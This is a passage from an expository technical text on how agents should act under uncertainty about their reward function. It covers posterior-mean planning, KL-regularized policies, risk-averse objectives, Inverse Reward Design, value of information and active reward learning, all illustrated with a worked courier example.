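### Values and behaviours

An agent that won't learn more about the reward before it has to choose should average the candidate rewards and plan with the mean. If it instead averages the best achievable return under each candidate, it can overvalue an option. Suppose one road leads to a junction where one turning is worth 10 and the other 0, and the agent thinks each turning is equally likely to be the good one. Another road is worth a sure 6. Under the mean reward, each turning is worth 5, so the agent correctly takes the other road. The best achievable return at the junction is 10 under both candidates,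 so an agent that averages those returns gets 10 and heads for the junction, where it still doesn't know which way to turn and can expect only 5. The average of 10 would be right only if the agent were going to learn which turning was good before choosing one.

Averaging what the agent would do under each candidate reward is also a mistake. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The options are a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 and a 1-hour flight for $9. Alice asks for the shortest flight, which suggests reward weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. But she has mostly booked cheap flights in the past, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

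If both sets of weights are equally likely, the cheapest and the shortest flight each have an expected reward of −50. Tossing a coin between them also gives −50, at an average of $5 and 5 hours. The mean weights are both −5, and the best flight under these costs $2 and takes 5 hours, with an expected reward of −35. In the paper, the preferred behaviour is for the assistant to check with Alice before booking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for behaviour between the two extremes, but they use it to infer a new distribution over reward functions and still assume that the agent maximizes expected reward under that distribution.

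### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize it for moving too far from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from the new policy π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. For one prompt, the objective is

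E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on the policy but not on the reward function, so it stays the same when the agent averages over candidates. Only the first term changes, and it becomes the expected value of the mean reward. The theorem therefore holds with the penalty included.

The penalty does change the shape of the best policy. For candidate rᵢ, that policy is

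πᵢ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and has to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to earlier work in control theory and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives rᵢ(y) = β log(πᵢ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Zᵢ. After substituting this into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

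β log Zᵢ − β KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Since the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = πᵢ, the best policy is πᵢ.

For an uncertain agent, the mean reward takes the place of rᵢ. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the best policy is proportional to

π₁(y)^p₁ × π₂(y)^p₂ × …

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. This is a geometric average of the candidates' best policies, which the agent then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. It differs from a mixture, p₁π₁(y) + p₂π₂(y) + …, which is what the agent would follow if it picked a candidate at random and then acted as if that candidate were certainly right.

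The next table applies this to the courier, with β = 2 and a reference policy that chooses each route a third of the time.

| Policy | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for garden weight 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best for garden weight −4 | 0.0003 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Normalized geometric average | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Mixture | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The geometric average favours Middle, as the courier with no penalty does, while the mixture favours Short. After subtracting the penalty, the geometric average scores 6.27 and the mixture 5.94. A candidate that gives an option almost no probability sharply lowers the geometric average for that option, even if the candidate is unlikely, but it lowers the mixture's probability of that option by at most the candidate's own probability.

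A mixture is the right average for prediction. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses a mixture when a model has to predict the next output but is unsure which task it has been given, and uses the exponential formula for choosing outputs under a reward. The mixture is also the right average for forecasting which route a fully informed courier would take, given this penalty.

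The logarithm of a policy contains its reward, so averaging log-probabilities is a way of averaging rewards. One method in *RewardUQ* does this by switching off random parts of a trained policy's network. Each resulting version has an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, and the method averages these rewards. The result is the implicit reward of the geometric average of the versions' policies.

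Anyone who combines separately trained policies in this way also has to check the penalty strength β used to train each one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratio of reward to β can be recovered from a policy. If one policy was trained with β = 2 and another with β = 4, their geometric average gives the second reward half the weight it should have relative to the first.

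Hahami and colleagues derive a different average from a model in which an answer with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Averaging this probability over the posterior, and then converting back to a reward, gives

β log E_P[exp(r(y)/β)]

This is never less than the mean reward, by Jensen's inequality. If the reward is normally distributed, the difference is the reward's variance divided by 2β, so the policy favours answers whose reward is uncertain. With β = 2, the courier would score Short at 9.6 and Middle at 7.6. Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under their assumption about optimality. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent that conditions on being "optimal" is not maximizing its expected reward minus the penalty. The two approaches converge as β grows.

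The theorem can fail if the objective includes a penalty that depends on the candidate rewards rather than only on the policy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use such a penalty to discourage an agent from closing off options. For each candidate, it measures how much an action would reduce the return the agent could still achieve, counting any increase as zero, and then averages these reductions over the posterior. Suppose an action in a one-step problem lowers the return by 3 under one candidate and raises it by 3 under another, and the two are equally likely. These changes cancel in the mean reward, so an agent that used only the mean would compute a penalty of 0. The correct penalty is 1.5, and it would be 15 if the changes were 30 instead of 3. The agent therefore needs to know the spread of its posterior, as it also does when it values a policy by a concave function of the return.

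## How attitudes to risk bring the spread back in

An agent that maximizes expected reward uses only the mean reward function from its posterior. If it also cares how much a policy's return varies across candidate reward functions, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the courier scores each route by its mean reward minus one standard deviation. Under the usual posterior, Middle scores 7.2 − 1.6 = 5.6 and beats Long, which always scores 5. The posterior that puts probability 0.1 on a garden weight of −8 and 0.9 on 0 has the same mean reward function, but it makes Middle worth either 0 or 8, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Middle then scores 7.2 − 2.4 = 4.8, so the courier switches to Long.

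### Scoring a distribution of returns

Each candidate reward function gives a policy one return, and the posterior says how probable each of these returns is. A risk-averse agent judges the policy by some property of this distribution other than its mean. The simplest option is to subtract a multiple k of the standard deviation:

score = E_P[J(π, R)] − k × SD_P[J(π, R)]

Short scores 6 − 8k, Middle 7.2 − 1.6k and Long 5, so the courier takes Middle when k is below 1.375 and Long when it is above. The penalty can push a route's score below the worst reward either candidate gives it, as happens to Short when k is above 2 and its score falls below −10. The penalty also treats unusually high rewards as risk. A fourth route worth 6 to a relaxed customer and 26 to a strict one would beat Long under both candidates. But its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 8, so with k = 1 it scores 2 and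 loses to Long.

Other measures depend only on the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk is the highest return that a policy reaches or beats with some chosen probability. At a probability of 75%, this is 10 for Short, because the customer is relaxed with probability 0.8. A courier who uses this measure therefore takes Short, and would do so even if a strict customer valued it at −1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes such losses into account by averaging the returns over the worst fraction q of the distribution. Over the worst 20%, it is −10 for Short, 4 for Middle and 5 for Long.

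With only a few candidates, the worst fraction may have to include part of one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that handles this:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E_P[max(0, σ − J(π, R))] / q }

For Middle and q = 0.5, the best σ is 8, and the formula gives 8 − (0.2 × 4)/0.5 = 6.4. This is the weighted average of 4 (weight 0.2) and 8 (weight 0.3). The courier takes Long if q is below about 0.27 and Middle if it is above.

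Judging each route by its worst case is the limit of this approach, and it ignores the probabilities. The courier would take Long even if the customer were strict with probability 0.001. Under a normal posterior, which allows weights of any size, every route that touched the garden would have a worst case of minus infinity.

A courier could instead minimize the largest regret under any candidate. This favours Middle, which is never more than 2 worse than the best route. Choosing at random, with a 1 in 16 chance of Short and Middle otherwise, does slightly better, with an expected regret of 1.875 under either candidate. However, the choice can depend on routes that the courier doesn't take. Adding a route worth 2 to a relaxed customer and 10 to a strict one would raise Middle's largest regret to 6 and leave Long's at 5, so a courier choosing a single route would switch to Long.

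| Objective | Short | Middle | Long | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7.2 | 5 | Middle |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | −2 | 5.6 | 5 | Middle |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | −10 | 4 | 5 | Long |
| Average of worst 50% | 2 | 6.4 | 5 | Middle |
| Average of worst 20% | −10 | 4 | 5 | Long |
| Worst case | −10 | 4 | 5 | Long |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 15 | 2 | 5 | Middle |

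### Two places for a concave function

Economists usually model a dislike of risk with a concave utility function U, so that each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before. An agent with an uncertain reward function can apply U in two places. Let G be the total reward that it actually collects, which may depend on luck as well as on the candidate:

inside each candidate: E_P[ E_π[ U(G) ] ]

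across candidates: E_P[ U( E_π[ G ] ) ]

In the first version, U transforms the reward of each course of events. We can then swap the order of the two averages, as in the proof of the theorem. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain of a single utility function, which assigns each course of events the posterior mean of its transformed reward. In the second version, U transforms the expected return under each candidate reward function, so we cannot swap the averages.

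Suppose U is the square root and two candidates are equally likely. Under both candidates, option A yields 0 or 10 with even odds, depending on traffic. Option B always yields 0 under the first candidate and 10 under the second. If U is applied inside, to each return, both options score half of √10, or about 1.58. If U is applied across candidates, to the expected return under each one, B still scores 1.58, but A scores √5, or about 2.24, because its expected return is 5 under either candidate. An agent that applies U across candidates therefore dislikes uncertainty about the customer but doesn't mind uncertainty about traffic.

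The second kind of agent may also prefer a coin toss between two options to either option. Let option C yield 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. B and C each score 1.58, but a coin toss between them has an expected return of 5 under both candidates, so it scores 2.24. An agent with a single utility function never strictly prefers a toss to both options, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. Therefore, no posterior-mean utility, whether of transformed rewards or any others, can reproduce this agent's preferences.

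*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts the two versions for an agent that is unsure which model of its environment is right, and argues that the second matters more for learning agents. The first version penalizes option B, where the only uncertainty is about which candidate is correct, so the paper is not quite right to describe that version as sensitive only to chance within each model.

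The second version closely resembles a model in economics from *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005). In that model, a person who is unsure which probabilities are correct applies an increasing function to the expected utility under each set of probabilities, then averages the results. This separates what the person believes about the probabilities from how much they dislike not knowing them. *Decision under normative uncertainty* deals with uncertainty about value itself. It shows that when both the facts and the values are uncertain, there are several ways to formulate "maximize expected value", and they can recommend different decisions and attitudes to risk.

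Hahami and colleagues use an exponential function to make language model training cautious. For an answer whose reward r is uncertain, they replace r with

−β log E_P[exp(−r/β)]

This is the pessimistic counterpart of their formula that favours uncertain answers. They derive it by imagining an adversary who can replace the posterior with a worse distribution but incurs a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from it. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β nears zero. With β = 1, Short is worth −8.4 to the courier, Middle 5.5 and Long 5. The courier switches from Middle to Long when β falls below about 0.62.

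If the reward is normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, this shortcut can be far too pessimistic. With β = 1, it values Short at 6 − 32 = −26. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the candidates could give a value below the worst of them. They still recommend the shortcut for small groups of reward models, which contain too little information to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

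Risk adjustments applied to each answer's reward separately produce a single ordinary reward function, which the usual training methods can maximize. The spread of the posterior affects the policy only through that function.

### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, rejected the posterior mean because they wanted the robot's uncertainty to change its plans. In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects dirt and grass but doesn't think of lava, so her function gives lava an arbitrary value and the robot may drive straight into it.

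Their remedy begins by treating Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and not as a definition of it. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote down and w a candidate for the weights she really has in mind. The model of Alice is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(α w · μ̃)

where μ̃ is the feature expectations of a robot that follows w̃ in the environment she designed it for, and α measures how good a designer she is. She is likely to write weights that produce good behaviour there by her own standards. Computing the posterior exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward function she might have written. One of their approximations avoids this by pretending that Alice had given α demonstrations, each with feature expectations μ̃, and running inverse reinforcement learning on those.

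Alice's training environment contains no lava, so candidate rewards that differ only in their lava weight explain her choice of reward function equally well. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the posterior-mean reward gives lava a weight of zero, and a robot that plans with it will cross lava whenever that route is shorter. "Inverse Reward Design" says that planning by expectation would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

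Instead, they drew a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. They did this in two ways, shown here for a path ξ with states s₀, s₁ and so on:

whole path: maximize over ξ the value of min_w [ w · φ(s₀) + w · φ(s₁) + … ]

each step: maximize over ξ the value of min_w [ w · φ(s₀) ] + min_w [ w · φ(s₁) ] + …

The second method is more pessimistic because it can use a different worst candidate at each step. Suppose a path crosses one cell of sand and one of mud. One candidate gives sand −3 and mud 1, and the other gives sand 1 and mud −3. The path is worth −2 under both candidates, but the step-by-step method scores it at −6. A robot using that method would choose a detour worth −4 under both candidates instead.

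The step-by-step method is also easier to compute. Taking the minimum in each state produces a single reward function, so the robot can use ordinary planning methods. The whole-path minimum doesn't break down into a reward per state, so planning for it requires other techniques.

In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step method avoided problems much more reliably than the whole-path method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that this was because they had only a sample of the posterior. The whole-path method needs one sampled candidate that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, while the step-by-step method needs only some pessimistic candidate for each kind. With sampling, the amount of caution also depends on the sample size. A courier who drew ten candidates would fail to draw the strict customer about 11% of the time, and would then take Short.

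"Inverse Reward Design" tested the approach in Lavaland, a grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In two simple versions, the robot could identify terrain directly. The first version only added lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.

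In two harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She turned these into a reward function either by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, or by training a classifier to recognize the terrains and basing the reward on its output.

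The failure rate was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simple versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took Alice's function literally often touched it. In the sensor test, the cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed. Results were similar with the linear formula, even though nothing in the data marked lava as a category. Every method did worse with the classifier, which often labelled at least one lava cell as a target.

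This was good evidence that the robot could notice unfamiliar terrain, but it doesn't show how much worse the pessimism made the robot's routes, because counting contacts with lava does not penalize long detours. Since the comparison was with a literal reading of Alice's function, the experiment also didn't separate the benefit of using the posterior from the benefit of planning for its worst case.

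### Choosing a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that adding the same vector c to the features of every option can change a cautious agent's choice, although it doesn't change the choice of an agent that maximizes expected reward. The addition raises every option's reward by w · c. This amount is the same for all options under any one candidate w, but it differs between candidates, so it can change which candidate is the worst one for an option.

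The courier measures minutes and metres of garden relative to the ordinary road, which crosses no garden. To measure them relative to Middle instead, the courier subtracts 8 minutes and 1 metre from every route's figures. Short is then worth 2 to a relaxed customer and −14 to a strict one, Long is worth −3 and 1, and Middle is worth 0 to both. The next table gives each route's worst case for each of four reference points.

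| Reference point | Short | Middle | Long | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | −10 | 4 | 5 | Long |
| Short | 0 | −2 | −5 | Short |
| Middle | −14 | 0 | −3 | Middle |
| Long | −15 | −1 | 0 | Long |

Each route wins when it is the reference point, because the reference always scores 0 and another route can score more than 0 only if it is better than the reference under every candidate. An arbitrary choice of where to put zero on the feature scales could therefore determine which route is chosen. Minimizing the largest regret avoids this problem because it compares each route with the best one for each candidate, so any added constant cancels.

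Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the robot's starting state is worth 0 under every candidate reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average features from training are worth 0, it tends to do what it would have done in training. The third option compares each path with all other possible paths, so the robot looks for one that does relatively well under every candidate. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

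Brown and colleagues showed that the reference point can change a robot's route. A demonstrator walks to an exit along white cells, avoiding red ones, and the robot then has to start from a corner the demonstration never reached. The shortest way out from there crosses red cells. If the robot maximizes CVaR over the worst 5% of its own returns, it takes a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer route would cross many of them. If it measures its return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoids red completely. The demonstrator also walked on white, so a large penalty for white lowers both returns, while a large penalty for red lowers only the robot's.

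### Avoiding good surprises

Worst-case planning keeps the robot away from lava because some candidate reward functions give lava a very low value. For the same reason, the robot would avoid anything else that was absent from the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that this would include "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold", and expected that asking the designer would address the problem. The robot in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) plans cautiously while also asking a person to compare reward functions in batches of new environments. Liampas calls the avoidance of good things "blindness to success" and says more sophisticated planning methods might reduce it.

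Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how far the posterior can be trusted. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, which gives some reason to stay close to the familiar. But they analyse limiting the agent's capabilities as the remedy, and a worst-case reward is still a fixed objective. Brown and colleagues warn that an agent that plans only for unlikely disasters may behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They would have a car treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but see less need for a robot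 vacuum cleaner to be cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. An agent that maximizes expected reward can also be cautious. If it gives lava a 10% chance of being worth −1,000 and otherwise 0, the mean is −100, and the agent will take a long detour to avoid it. Extra pessimism is easiest to defend when the posterior probably understates such dangers, or when the person the agent serves would willingly give up some expected reward for safety.

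### Later methods

Brown and colleagues let the user choose a compromise, by maximizing

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 this is the posterior-mean objective, and with λ = 0 it depends only on the tail. A courier who takes the tail to be the worst 20% would choose Middle for any λ above about 0.31. For a finite set of states with known dynamics, a computer can find the best policy efficiently by solving a linear program.

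One test of the method used a factory whose machines age through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, increasingly so as a machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the policy that maximized the mean reward never replaced parts. The policy that considered only the worst 1% always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Policies between these two gave up a little expected return for much smaller losses in the worst cases.

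*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the same objective to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. At each training step, the method finds the sampled rewards under which the current policy does worst and gives them extra weight. In one test, a robot could cut through a grey region whose effect on the reward averaged +5 but had a 5% chance of being −500. (The printed formula subtracts these numbers, but the description fits only if they are added.) With a high λ the robot went straight through, and with a low λ it took a longer path around. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy on both the mean and the tail.

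They also compared the cautious objective directly with the posterior mean, which the Lavaland experiment had not done. A robot arm learned from five comparisons in which it never entered a certain region, so the weight on that region could be anything from −1 to 1. The mean weight happened to be positive. In later tests, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its goal. An agent trained on the mean reward spent an average of 13.5 of 200 steps in the region, compared with 1.7 for the cautious agent. Both stayed at the goal for about the same time.

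A second task was to collect rubbish while keeping out of a grey border. The cautious agent picked up 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 1.6 for the agent trained on the mean reward. The posterior was based on only three comparisons, and the mean reward for being in the white area was about the same as for picking up rubbish, so the second agent had little reason to collect any. These results show that caution can help when a posterior rests on little evidence, but Javed and colleagues report the best λ for each task and measure success under one true reward, not on average over the candidates.

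*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a set of candidate reward functions instead of a posterior. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with an imperfect one, the proxy, in the states that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent plans for the worst candidate. The correlation places no limit on how bad the reward could be in states that the reference policy never visits, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid those states. All the candidates have the same average and spread under the reference policy, which gives them a common reference point and scale.

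They recognized that such a large set of candidates could make the agent too cautious, so they added a version that limits the candidates to weighted sums of known features. Across five environments, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and language model training, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. The version with known features lost much of its advantage when the true reward used features missing from its list.

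Protecting against low returns can increase regret. Petrik and colleagues describe a choice between one option with a known value and several uncertain options with higher means. An agent that subtracts a large enough multiple of the standard deviation from each mean takes the known option, so its regret is large whenever one of the others turns out to be much better. The courier who switches to Long to protect against low returns raises the largest possible regret from 2 to 5, and the expected regret from 1.8 to 4. In their simulations, Petrik and colleagues measured the level that regret stays below with 90% probability, and found no multiple that gave a lower level than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean.

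## When more can be learned about the reward

So far we have assumed, as the fifth premise, that no further evidence about the reward would arrive in time to affect the courier's choice of route. Now suppose the courier can telephone the customer before setting off, and the customer will say truthfully whether the garden matters. The courier takes Short if it doesn't and Long if it does, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Without the call, the best the courier can do is 7.2, from Middle, so the call raises the expected reward by 1.8.

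Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Here it equals Middle's expected regret, because a perfect answer makes the courier fully informed. So no question about the reward can be worth more than the lowest expected regret an agent can achieve without asking.

Less reliable answers are worth less. In the next table, customers of either kind give the right answer 90% or 60% of the time.

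| Reliability | Customer's answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of a strict customer afterwards | Best route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | "I don't mind" | 0.74 | 0.03 | Short | 9.46 |
| 90% | "I mind" | 0.26 | 0.69 | Middle | 5.23 |
| 60% | "I don't mind" | 0.56 | 0.14 | Middle | 7.43 |
| 60% | "I mind" | 0.44 | 0.27 | Middle | 6.91 |

With 90% reliability, the expected reward averages 8.36, so the answer is worth 1.16. With 60% reliability, the courier takes Middle whatever the customer says and the average is still 7.2, so the answer is worth nothing even though it changes the courier's beliefs. A single answer has value only when its reliability exceeds about 64%.

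### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

Let b be the agent's belief about the reward, and let V(b) be the highest expected return it can get if it must act on that belief now. For the courier, a belief is the probability p of a strict customer. Short scores 10 − 20p, Middle 8 − 4p and Long 5, and V is the highest of these three straight lines at each p. The best route changes from Short to Middle at p = 1/8 and from Middle to Long at p = 3/4. The lines for Short and Long also cross at p = 1/4, but the best route doesn't change there because Middle scores higher than both. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that only crossings on the upper envelope, the highest line at each point, change the best action.

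The highest of several straight lines is always convex. To prove this for V, take two beliefs b₁ and b₂ and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Any fixed policy's expected return under the mixture is λ times its return under b₁ plus 1 − λ times its return under b₂. Those two returns can't exceed V(b₁) and V(b₂), so

V(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≤ λV(b₁) + (1 − λ)V(b₂)

The same argument works for any number of beliefs. When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the beliefs it might hold after an answer, weighted by the chance of each answer, average to its present belief. In the 90% case, 0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.2. Putting the possible later beliefs into the inequality shows that the average of V after the answer is at least V(b). The agent could ignore the answer and do what it had already planned, so having the answer can't lower its expected return.

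An unlucky answer can still do harm. A strict customer who wrongly says "I don't mind" sends the courier down Short for a reward of −10, when Middle would have given 4. The result also requires the answer to be free, the asking to leave everything else unchanged, and the agent to judge its options by plain expectation. (The off-switch game, in which a robot can let a person veto its plan, relies on the same inequality.)

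The spread of the posterior affects the value of asking, even though it doesn't affect the immediate choice. The earlier posterior, with probability 0.1 on a garden weight of −8 and 0.9 on 0, has the same mean as the usual one, so the courier takes Middle under both. But a perfect answer is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 7.2 = 2.3 under the earlier posterior, compared with 1.8 under the usual one. It is worth nothing to a courier who is certain that the weight is −0.8.

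Because questions take up people's time, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language model agents a rule that subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value of information. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. The language model itself estimates the probabilities, including how a user with given preferences would answer. The rule accounts for the stakes, unlike the common method of asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. In one test, an agent had to identify animals and diagnose diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal identification.

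The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on the animals and diseases, while the best alternative scored 3.65. But at a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than never asking, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. So unless the loss was due to chance, the model's probabilities were probably wrong. Dong and colleagues found that the models they tested were less well calibrated on diseases than on animals.

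### Where the proof of the theorem fails

The theorem doesn't cover the policy of asking first and then choosing a route, because the proof needs feature expectations that are the same whichever weights are correct. Under this policy they differ. A relaxed customer's answer leads to Short, which saves 10 minutes and crosses 5 metres of garden, while a strict customer's answer leads to Long, which saves 5 minutes and crosses none.

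A courier who overlooked this would average the features and the weights separately. The policy saves 9 minutes and crosses 4 metres of garden on average, and the mean garden weight is −0.8, so the courier would score it at 9 − 0.8 × 4 = 5.8. This is less than Middle's 7.2, so the courier would turn down a free and perfect answer. The policy's true expected reward is 9. The difference of 3.2 is the covariance between the garden weight and the metres crossed, which is positive because the courier crosses the garden only when the customer doesn't mind. The return under weights w is w · μ(π, w), which is no longer linear in w because μ also depends on w.

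To plan correctly, the agent has to treat the reward function as a hidden part of the state of the world. This turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent never sees the full state and acts on its belief about it. Boutilier formulated preference elicitation this way in 2002. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The agent can either ask a question, which has a cost and yields a possibly mistaken answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. Without discounting, the value of a belief b is the larger of

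acting now: max over decisions d of J(d, R̄_b)

asking: max over questions q of { −c(q) + Σ P(answer | q, b) V\*(b after the answer) }

where R̄_b is the mean reward under b, c(q) is the cost of the question, and V\* is the value of a belief when the agent may go on asking. The theorem still holds inside this formula, because the mean reward is all the agent needs to evaluate an immediate decision. It needs the rest of the belief to predict the answers and what it would do after each one.

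Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar reduction for their game between a human and a robot. Finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with the reward parameter. The robot can act optimally by tracking only the state of the world and its belief about the reward. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than general cooperative games in which each player has private observations, but POMDPs are still hard to solve.

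### Looking more than one question ahead

An agent can avoid most of this work by considering one question at a time, as Chajewska, Koller and Parr did for medical advice. It compares the expected return after one more answer with that of acting now. Boutilier pointed out that if no single answer could change the decision, such an agent never asks anything, even when a series of answers would be valuable.

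For example, one 60% reliable answer is worth nothing to the courier. But suppose the courier can ask two members of the household whose mistakes are independent. If both say that the customer doesn't mind, the probability of a strict customer falls to 0.1, which is below 1/8, so the courier takes Short, which then scores 8 compared with 7.6 for Middle. This pair of answers has probability 0.32, and no other pair changes the route, so the two questions together are worth 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.128.

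Suppose each question reduces the courier's reward by 0.05. A courier who looks only one question ahead expects no benefit from asking and sets off down Middle. A courier who plans further ahead asks once, stops asking if the answer is "minds", and otherwise asks again. This plan uses 1.56 questions on average, which reduces the expected reward by 0.05 × 1.56 = 0.078 and leaves an average net gain of 0.05. An agent with thousands of possible reward functions may need many answers before any of them affects its decision.

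### Which questions to ask

Researchers in active reward learning look for questions that teach an agent the most from few answers. A common criterion is mutual information, the average amount by which an answer will reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward, measured as entropy. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) used it in *Active Inverse Reward Design* to improve on Inverse Reward Design. In their example, Alice programs an assistant to buy flights and forgets to penalize overnight ones. The assistant can't infer from her reward function how much she dislikes them, because the best of the flights she used to tune it was a daytime one. It asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. In simulations,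 after about five answers, even randomly chosen small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than the original method did.

Mutual information measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not the answer could change a decision. Long is best for any garden weight below −3, so finding out whether a strict customer's weight is −4 or −40 removes a lot of uncertainty but can't change what the courier does for that customer. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps. Only two plans could be optimal, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs to ask two questions instead of four, one about the apple and one about the corn.

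Their method samples reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) also shows that learning the reward much more accurately can improve the policy only slightly. Its method designs new environments in which to ask questions. On real street maps, it reduced the error in the learned reward by 97% compared with the best rival method, but the accuracy of the resulting policy rose by only one percentage point. Accuracy was already about 90%, which left little room for improvement.

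Some older criteria for choosing where to query the expert can pick states that reveal little about which action is best. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a state where one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. The first action is best either way, but a method that queries states where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain would choose this state over one where the best action is unknown. Another method requests demonstrations in states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a small grid world with a "jail" that nobody can leave, every action in jail is equally good, so the expert acts at random there. The method chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

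Bajgar and colleagues instead ask for the demonstrations that are most informative about where their current policy falls short. They want a policy whose regret is below a chosen threshold with high probability, and they prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to find one. The bound is extremely loose. It exceeds two billion for 100 states, four actions and a 10% chance of failure, while in an experiment with 100 states, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states needed about 50. That version did much better than methods aimed at learning the reward itself when there were only two possible starting states, because much of the grid was irrelevant. The two approaches did about equally well when the agent could start anywhere.

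Several papers from 2026 report progress on the number of answers needed:

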